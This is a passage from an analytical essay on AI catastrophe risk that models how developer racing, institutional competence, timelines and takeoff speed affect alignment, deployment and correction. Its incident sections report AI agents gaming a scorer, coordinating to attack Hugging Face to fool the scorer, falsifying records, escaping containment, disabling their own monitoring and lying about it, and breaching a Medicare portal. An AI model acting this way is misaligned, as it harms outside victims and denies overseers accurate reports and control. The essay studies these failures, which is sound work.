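In the same model, racing undoes part of any improvement in safety. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept to their original speed. But they respond by putting more of their computing power into capability research, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. A common cause can offset progress in this way because the people who benefit from progress on one step also control the next.

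### How competition can reduce the risk

Competition also rewards companies for some kinds of safety. A company whose agent deletes users' files will lose customers and may be sued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. But competition rewards companies only for preventing faults that customers notice, and courts couldn't award damages after humans had permanently lost control.

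Competition among several developers of similar strength may also prevent any one of them, or its AI system, from gaining a decisive advantage. As Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner, this protects people only if some of the competing systems are on their side.

A developer with a long lead can be careful without being overtaken. In the 2013 model, the leader takes every precaution once its margin Δ is at least as large as e. Weaker competitors have a reason to gamble, and the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this kind of behaviour. Compared with a close race, a long lead therefore makes alignment failure less likely, but it would also make a misaligned system harder to contain and correct.

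### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, used to require the company to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The news site Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.1, which took effect in April.

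OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Such a clause makes sense for one company, since holding back achieves less if an equally dangerous system is already available. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others. Armstrong and his colleagues described the same process, in which each team takes slightly fewer safety precautions in response to the others.

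A company that refuses work on safety grounds may also lose it to a rival. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after such a dispute and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI, which says it has many of the same concerns as Anthropic, announced that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks.

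### Doubts about release

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

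OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September gave a similar account in public. He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

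Developers have sometimes held back anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. A simple racing model would not predict OpenAI slowing down while its main rival carried on.

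The restraint was brief, though. By September 1, OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly, while at first limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public. The same week, Anthropic updated its models to address complaints about cost and excessive refusals.

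### Agreements to slow down

Rivals who would all prefer a slower race could agree to slow down. In July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". By September the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

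On September 12 Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown and that this would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

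The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that companies should not replace individual responsibility with collective restraint, and that a competitive market allows for both responsibility and real progress. But if Gan's model is right, slowing down alone would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. It would also achieve much less than a common rule, because rivals would only partly match the slowdown. A voluntary pledge would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

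Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to permit safety talks between companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure the talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

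Karpf's point matters for the design of an agreement because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position, which gives the others less reason to accept it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits until the follower has caught up, and both keep pace with safety only after that. None of this makes an antitrust waiver a good idea in itself, since companies could use safety talks to limit harmless competition. A narrow waiver with outside monitoring would reduce that danger, and the monitoring would also help the companies trust one another. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September includes audits but no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

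### The United States and China

Antitrust law doesn't apply between countries, but they have no common government to enforce an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for rival countries to cooperate on safety research. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

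If advanced AI arrives soon, the United States will probably be in the lead, as Forethought argues, and a lead should allow for some caution. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the size of the lead divided by the level of hostility. States that regard a rival's success as a disaster therefore need a much longer lead to be equally safe than companies that would only lose sales. Officials may also misjudge the gap, and if they believe that China is just behind, they will act as if the lead were small even when it is large.

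### How well the models fit

Companies' behaviour in 2026 fits the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model better than it fits the 2013 model. Many of those involved say they would slow down if others did, but few want to do so alone. Their interest in restraint grew after the July break-in at Hugging Face made the shared danger more obvious. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

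There are other explanations for the caution. Companies that are about to sell shares have reason to avoid a scandal, and publicly supporting a slowdown commits them to little until somebody enforces it. Delaying a release is also easier than delaying research. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use can appear careful while using that model to help build the next one. OpenAI did pause training in September, which is harder to explain as a gesture, but it was responding to incidents involving its own systems.

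Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is stronger evidence of racing, because the company had promised to accept a disadvantage and then cited competition when it withdrew the promise. We can't tell from the evidence how much safety work companies have given up overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have also added safeguards this year, and we can't observe what they would have done without rivals.

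### The shift for each step

At this driver's high setting, the leading developers give up much of the safety work they would otherwise do, and at the low setting they give up almost none. The shifts are rough judgements and don't account for racing also bringing advanced AI sooner.

| Step | Shift from intense racing | Plausible range | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | +1 point | 0 to +2 | More autonomy, but companies already sell agents |
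| Alignment fails | +15 | +5 to +25 | Less safety work, but customers want reliability |
| Deployed anyway | +25 | +10 to +40 | Delay helps rivals, but accidents are expensive |
| Correction fails | +15 | −5 to +30 | Reluctance to pause or recall, but rivals can check one another |

Deployment has the largest shift because a rival's progress puts the most direct pressure on a developer's decision to release a system. If intense racing is as likely as not, and Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 38 percent for the last three steps are the midpoints, then the probabilities with intense racing are 47.5, 77.5 and 45.5 percent, which multiply to 16.7 percent. Without it, they are 32.5, 52.5 and 30.5 percent, which multiply to 5.2 percent. The average of the two products is 11.0 percent, compared with 9.9 percent from multiplying the overall rates.

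The result is heavily influenced by how racing affects correction. If rivals check one another so well that intense racing makes correction five percentage points less likely to fail, the average drops to 10.0 percent, and ignoring the dependence causes almost no error.

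## How competently institutions respond

Even a developer with no rivals could overlook a danger, or notice it and respond badly. *Civilizational competence* is the ability of companies, governments and the public to notice a danger and act on it in time. Carlsmith named a general lack of it as one possible reason several steps might go wrong together. Soares thinks the world has very little such competence.

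### Wasted warnings

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects the final stage of AI development to resemble *Catch-22*, a war novel in which everyone fumbles, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a war film in which soldiers carry out a clear mission. If he is right, people could fail at alignment even if it isn't especially hard. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a program will have no bugs. Programmers know how to fix bugs, but the work takes time and attention, and he expects alignment to get too little of both.

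A faulty system wouldn't have to look very good to get released, either. Soares imagines employees who point out one flaw after another but have little influence, while their colleagues persuade themselves that everything is fine.

His example for correction is the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks. He asked whether the world would now stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly in order to study them, and whether it would build and maintain the means to produce vaccines quickly. He bet that it would do neither. He expects AI to be much harder to restrict than gain-of-function research, because AI has obvious benefits and enormous business interests behind it, while gain-of-function research has, in his view, dubious benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it.

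Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling". The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, gives more recent evidence for it in the essay *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026). Experts have long recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but the law still doesn't require it.

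The essay also suggests that AI companies leave feasible safety work undone. SaferAI's highest rating is Anthropic's 35 percent, but a company that adopted the best practices found across the industry would score 59 percent. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, once thought that solving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks that some 40 fairly easy measures might remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to implement. Soares's point about bugs is similar.

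### When incompetence helps

Carlsmith has more faith in institutions than Soares does, but he points out that some kinds of incompetence make people safer. The public tends to distrust technology that seems frightening or ethically strange, such as nuclear power and cloning. Small accidents can cause a strong backlash, as they have for self-driving cars. He thinks the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage than the pandemic, is also instructive.

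He also expects long delays between an AI system's development and its widespread use, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology. He doesn't think an army would give the first advanced AI system it got control of its nuclear weapons.

Data centres, like nuclear reactors, are large and have known owners, so an alarmed public has an obvious target. But a country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, while advanced AI has no comparable substitute. Governments that would have closed a reactor after a minor accident may therefore tolerate much worse accidents from an AI company.

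### Ability and caution

Soares and Carlsmith are partly talking about different qualities. *Ability* is how well institutions can tell what is dangerous and carry out a response. *Caution* is how much they will give up to avoid a danger they are unsure about. The two can vary separately, just as how well a smoke alarm distinguishes smoke from steam is separate from how sensitive its owner sets it to be.

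Suppose companies want to release 100 AI systems, of which 20 are misaligned. The table compares four kinds of institutions, using invented numbers.

| Institutions are | Misaligned systems blocked | Aligned systems blocked | Misaligned systems released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and cautious | 19 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1 |
| Able but not cautious | 14 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 6 |
| Cautious but not able | 15 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 5 |
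| Neither | 3 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 17 |

The institutions in the two middle rows let through about the same number of misaligned systems, so caution can make up for a lack of ability. But caution also blocks 52 aligned systems, and people may eventually abandon a safeguard that raises so many false alarms.

A developer's competence probably matters more than its caution for alignment itself. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this works only if they don't train the model to make its reasoning look good. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Anthropic has admitted to accidentally training models this way more than once. The company knew about the danger, so more caution might not have helped, but better procedures would have. Caution does help alignment by giving researchers more time.

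Caution matters most when an institution decides whether to release an AI system, especially if nobody has good tests for misalignment. Even a competent institution can't learn much from poor tests, but if it is cautious, it can still refuse to take the risk.

Correction depends more on ability than on caution. A frightened government might shut down the wrong system, or shut down the right one while copies keep running elsewhere. Caution still matters, because it affects whether anyone acts after a small accident or waits for a large one.

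### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and others on an internal research prototype. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

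On July 8 some of the agents found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answers honestly. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

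Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how long OpenAI took to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

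OpenAI then invited two METR employees and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

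The investigators also acknowledged that if their report was too harsh, companies might not invite outsiders next time. This concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, and any investigator in their position would face the same conflict. They studied what the agents did from late June to July 13. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, earlier incidents in training, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Most of the evidence about how competently OpenAI responded therefore comes from OpenAI.

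OpenAI published its account on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs. Forlini notes that OpenAI's account was less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the instructions the company had given the agents.

### Two pauses and a set of rules

OpenAI had already begun to slow down, as its own safety framework required. On August 7 it told Axios that it would pause internal work with its new Astra model wherever security didn't meet a stricter standard (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack.

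As part of its security overhaul, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new monitoring increased the computing power needed for development by about 20 percent.

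OpenAI had another failure on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the model also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

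During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules now in force. The most advanced training has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for weaknesses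 in their containment. A model must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. Once someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds.

That would fix the September problem if it works in an emergency. It would have made little difference in July, because the attack on Hugging Face had died down by the end of July 13, almost a week before OpenAI received the alert that led it to its agents. The speed of the response still depends on monitoring, and ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had recently taken routine instructions as permission to weaken that monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

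### Governments before and after the attack

The US government had acted before the attack. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

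This was unusually cautious for a government that generally opposes AI regulation. But the arrangement concerns models that are about to be released, and the July attack happened during an internal test and was led by a prototype meant only for internal use. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the arrangement works, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

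An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government heard nothing until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for months, which would be a failure of ability, or the company knew and was slow to tell anyone, which would be a failure of caution.

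On November 16 California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim yet. A large penalty would give every developer a reason to improve its monitoring, though it might also make companies less willing to publish their mistakes.

### What the record supports

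Soares could point out that a leading AI company lost control of hundreds of agents and didn't know until after the victim had announced the attack. Two months later, with new safeguards in place, another model got out. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, and most dated from May or June, so the July attack was not the first sign of trouble. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models being tested got into real organisations' systems.

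Carlsmith could reply that the attack caused a tiny fraction of the trillion dollars of damage in his Power-seeking premise but still led to pauses, a withheld model, an outside investigation and a lawsuit. This is the strong backlash to small incidents that he predicted. It is also hard to reconcile with Soares's prediction that people would dismiss early failures as the mistakes of stupid systems.

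Both are partly right. OpenAI became much more cautious after July, but its ability to detect and stop misbehaviour lagged behind. That puts it closest to the third row of the table, which covers institutions that are cautious but not able.

The evidence about governments is thinner. Before the Hugging Face attack became known, *The current bottleneck is political will* counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. It also reported that news of Claude Mythos Preview made ministers' advisers more interested in cyberattacks but not in loss of control, and that some still asked whether it was "just hype". The essay cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who says a warning shot can change someone's mind only if it shows something they already regard as a sign of danger, is quick to recognise, and points to an obvious next step. The Hugging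 Face attack was easy to recognise, and the next step was clear for OpenAI, but a legislator would have found it much harder to decide what to do.

One episode can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expected some of what happened. Suppose someone thinks institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a record this mixed had a 50 percent chance if they are competent and a 40 percent chance if they aren't. The record should then raise her confidence in their competence only from 50 to 56 percent. Counting each incident separately would add little evidence, since many involved the same company and the same monitoring.

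The test was also fairly easy in some ways. The September pause lasted 11 days, which is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while competitors carried on. People can respond only to failures they discover, so the record leaves out any that nobody has noticed. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Soares's narrow band of capability would suggest the same. If this is the last warning, the response to it matters more than it would if many others were to follow.

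### Greenblatt's estimates

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is one of the few attempts to quantify how much the response matters. It compares futures with different amounts of political will to prevent an AI takeover. Plan A is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures.

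*The current bottleneck is political will* reports that he put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. In July 2026 he and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. His estimate is now about 19 percent for Plan A and still about 45 percent for Plan D. The difference has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26, partly because the 7 percent figure assumed a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

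These are one person's tentative judgements. A world in which the two countries sign such an agreement would probably differ from ours in other ways too. It might have had more frightening accidents or slower progress, so the agreement may account for only part of the difference. Political will is mostly a matter of caution. It can lead a government to fund more ability, but a government determined to act may still not know which systems are dangerous.

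### The shift for each step

The table treats ability and caution as separate drivers and gives the effect of each being low rather than high. These effects are rough judgements in percentage points, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| Step | Shift if ability is low | Shift if caution is low | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 0 | +1 (0 to +2) | Companies already sell agents |
| Alignment fails | +15 (+5 to +25) | +10 (0 to +20) | Poor procedures, or too little time |
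| Deployed anyway | +15 (+5 to +25) | +25 (+10 to +40) | With poor tests, willingness to wait matters most |
| Correction fails | +30 (+15 to +45) | +10 (−5 to +25) | Slow detection, or no response to small accidents |

If both drivers have even odds and Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 38 percent are the overall rates for the last three steps, these shifts give:

| Institutions are | Alignment fails | Deployed anyway | Correction fails | All three |
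|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and cautious | 27.5% | 45% | 18% | 2.2% |
| Able but not cautious | 37.5% | 70% | 28% | 7.4% |
| Cautious but not able | 42.5% | 60% | 48% | 12.2% |
| Neither | 52.5% | 85% | 58% | 25.9% |

Averaged over ability, the risk is 2.3 times as high when caution is low as when it is high. Greenblatt's updated figures differ by a similar factor, 2.4, though he compares more specific plans and his estimates are much higher.

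If ability and caution are unrelated and each row is equally likely, the true average is 11.9 percent, compared with 9.9 percent from multiplying the overall rates. Well-run institutions may tend to have both qualities, as Soares's discussion of general competence implies. If the first and last rows each have a probability of 35 percent and the middle rows 15 percent each, the average rises to 12.8 percent. Carlsmith's examples of helpful incompetence suggest the opposite pattern, in which clumsy institutions are also easily frightened. In the extreme case where every institution has exactly one of the two qualities and each is equally common, the average is 9.8 percent and the dependence between the steps almost disappears.

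## How the drivers depend on one another

A world with intense racing may also have careless institutions and an early AGI. If such drivers tend to occur together, more steps go wrong in the same worlds, and the steps depend on one another more strongly than they would if the drivers were independent. If one driver is usually strong when another is weak, their effects partly cancel.

For two drivers whose shifts simply add up, the covariance of steps A and B is

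Cov(A, B) = s₁t₁ × Var(D₁) + s₂t₂ × Var(D₂) + (s₁t₂ + s₂t₁) × Cov(D₁, D₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drivers' shifts of step A, t₁ and t₂ are their shifts of step B, and Var(D) is P(D) × (1 − P(D)). Each driver contributes one of the first two terms, and the last term is zero unless the drivers are correlated. For example, intense racing shifts alignment failure and correction failure by 15 points each, and low institutional ability shifts them by 15 and 30. If each driver has a 50 percent chance of being present, the covariance of the two steps is 0.017 when the drivers are uncorrelated. It rises to 0.024 if both are present or both absent in 70 percent of worlds, and to 0.034 if they always match.

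### Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Carlsmith thought the ease of alignment was nearly unrelated to the other variables. Lifland and Greenblatt discussed a possible exception in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a forum post defending the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt had been estimating whether AI systems that take over safety research could keep up with those improving capability if a company spent about 5 percent of its effort on safety. He guessed how much labour the safety work would need, then asked whether takeoff would be slow enough to allow that much.

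Lifland objected that the two quantities are connected. If a lot of research produces only small gains in capability, takeoff will be slow, but the same conditions probably make safety research less productive too. Greenblatt restated the argument with an example. If small experiments and theory reveal little about how large systems will behave, capability researchers make slow progress and safety researchers need more work to solve alignment. If small experiments are informative, both groups move quickly. So fast takeoff should tend to go with easier alignment, in the sense that alignment needs less research.

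Greenblatt mostly agreed but didn't see why this should change his probability of success. Lifland answered that the correlation makes middling outcomes more common. Suppose a fast takeoff leaves time for 10 units of safety research and a slow one for 40. An optimist thinks alignment needs 5 units if it is easy and 20 if it is hard, while a pessimist thinks it needs 20 or 80.

| Takeoff and alignment | Research done in time | Enough for the optimist? | Enough for the pessimist? |
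|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, easy | 40 | Yes (needs 5) | Yes (needs 20) |
| Slow, hard | 40 | Yes (needs 20) | No (needs 80) |
| Fast, easy | 10 | Yes (needs 5) | No (needs 20) |
| Fast, hard | 10 | No (needs 20) | No (needs 80) |

The middle two rows are equally favourable, because in both of them researchers do twice what the optimist thinks necessary and half of what the pessimist thinks necessary. If all four rows are equally likely, the optimist expects success 75 percent of the time and the pessimist 25 percent. If Lifland is right and the middle rows together cover 80 percent of worlds, the optimist's figure rises to 90 percent and the pessimist's falls to 10. The figures move apart because the correlation makes both outer rows less likely. The pessimist expects success only in the row where everything is favourable, and the optimist expects failure only in the row where nothing is.

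It is hard to know which of them to believe. Greenblatt guessed that the work would require around 100,000 AI agents working for 20 years each. He had earlier said that a million agents working for 100 years each would clearly change the situation. When the forum's head, Oliver Habryka, pointed out that this was 50 times as much, Greenblatt replied that the difference was within his margin of error.

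Greenblatt also gave a reason for the opposite correlation. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles. That single discovery could take AI far beyond human level with little further research, so takeoff would be fast. He thinks alignment would be harder in that case, plausibly because safety methods developed on earlier systems would not work on one built on a new principle. If this were the usual pattern, and the top and bottom rows covered 80 percent of worlds, the optimist would expect success in 60 percent of worlds and the pessimist in 40 percent.

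Both are arguments, and nobody has measured the correlation. Lifland's version holds only to the extent that the two kinds of research face the same obstacles. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought they largely would once AI systems did the research. At present, he wrote, capability researchers can work with existing systems while alignment researchers mostly have to wait for future ones, but that difference should shrink. Greenblatt thought safety research would still get worse feedback, because a scheming system tries to avoid detection. Shah replied that researchers can make progress on oversight and interpretability without a real schemer to study. Buck Shlegeris added that it was unclear whether such progress would reduce the danger from scheming.

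The experiments of August 2026 support a limited version of the argument, because AI did well on alignment faults that had a score but judged safety proposals poorly. A fast takeoff may therefore coincide with alignment that is easier to achieve but no easier to check. Because difficulty in checking is the stronger common cause of the later steps, this correlation is less reassuring than it first seems.

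### Timelines and takeoff speed

Quantitative models mostly imply that takeoff is faster if advanced AI arrives early. One example is the model Tom Davidson described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* while working for Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations. He also tried a figure 100,000 times smaller, which would bring AGI much closer.

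| Length of takeoff | Probability with central guess | Probability with lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI needs less computing power, the final stage of progress toward it is also likely to be short. Davidson also expected obstacles to grow with time. Developers have made progress partly by using a larger share of the world's chips for training, which can't continue indefinitely, and chip technology may approach its physical limits. Both obstacles are more likely to slow the final stage if it comes late.

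But a different uncertainty in the same model can produce the opposite relation. AI that can do part of the research makes AGI arrive sooner. If the requirement for AGI stays the same but this partly capable AI arrives only shortly before AGI, takeoff is fast by Davidson's definition. AGI also comes later, because researchers had less help from AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates many possible futures with different assumptions. The model measures how the time needed to double research speed changes after AI has automated all AI research, counting only improvements in *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 17 percent of simulations, each takes at most about 70 percent as long as the one before, the pace in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model.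 That share is 35 percent among simulations in which a superhuman programmer arrives in 2027. By Bayes' rule, simulations with doubling times that shrink this fast are about twice as likely as the average simulation to reach that milestone in 2027.

The project gives two reasons. Some assumptions make automation more useful both before and after the milestone, which brings the milestone forward and speeds up what follows. The modellers also specified that AI's coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly together, so the doubling from 17 to 35 percent is partly a result of what they assumed. Even among the early arrivals, almost two-thirds of simulations have a less aggressive takeoff.

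Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts the relation. He suspects that if AGI comes late, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. The first methods to succeed will probably use much of it inefficiently, leaving room for rapid improvement. Takeoff could therefore be extremely fast after long timelines.

The dates in the model also depend on shaky assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption, about how quickly AI systems become able to complete longer tasks, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A simulation could reach this milestone early mainly because of that assumption, which may have little bearing on takeoff. METR's simpler model can't settle whether it does, because it treats coding and research taste as one skill and makes no prediction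 about takeoff.

The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on task length. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* brought timelines slightly forward but lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff, because the model now includes the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed can therefore move in opposite directions. Early arrival can still be correlated with faster takeoff, because a delay that applies in every simulation can slow takeoffs generally and still leave the early ones faster than the late ones.

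The faster progress METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest thing to an observation of this dependence. If AI is already speeding up research, both an early arrival and a fast takeoff become more likely. The measurement gives some support to the first of the project's two reasons, but one company's acceleration can't show how the two drivers vary across possible worlds.

### Racing and timelines

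Competition attracts money for chips and researchers, which brings advanced AI sooner. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, compared with roughly $120 billion then spent each year on research into chips and AI software. Once companies and governments saw gains on that scale, they would have a reason to spend much more, and spending would have room to grow. Rapid growth in spending on training is also central to his scenarios in which takeoff lasts less than a year, so competition could make takeoff faster as well as earlier.

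The AI Futures Project gives a rough idea of how much such spending matters. When it lowered its projections for the leading developer's computing power and workforce, its predicted arrival date for a superhuman programmer moved about a year later. Ending a race could have a larger effect. But at the end of 2025, Lifland's own forecast for automated coding had a median of 2032, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance after 2085. A delay of a year or two is small compared with that range, so the link between racing and the arrival date is weak.

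Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect how hard companies race. A company that expects AGI in three years has much less time to recover from falling behind than one that expects it in thirty. Because the effect depends on the expected date, even a false belief that AGI is near can intensify a race, and the extra spending may then make AGI arrive sooner.

This second argument has a mixed record. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that AI has advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027* also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and prioritize acquiring chips, but as far as the forecasters could tell, this hadn't happened. Short timelines can also make rivals more willing to slow down, as suggested by the employees' statement of July 2026 and Amodei's proposal in September, which both came from people who thought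 dangerous systems were close. There would probably also be fewer competitors if dangerous systems arrived early.

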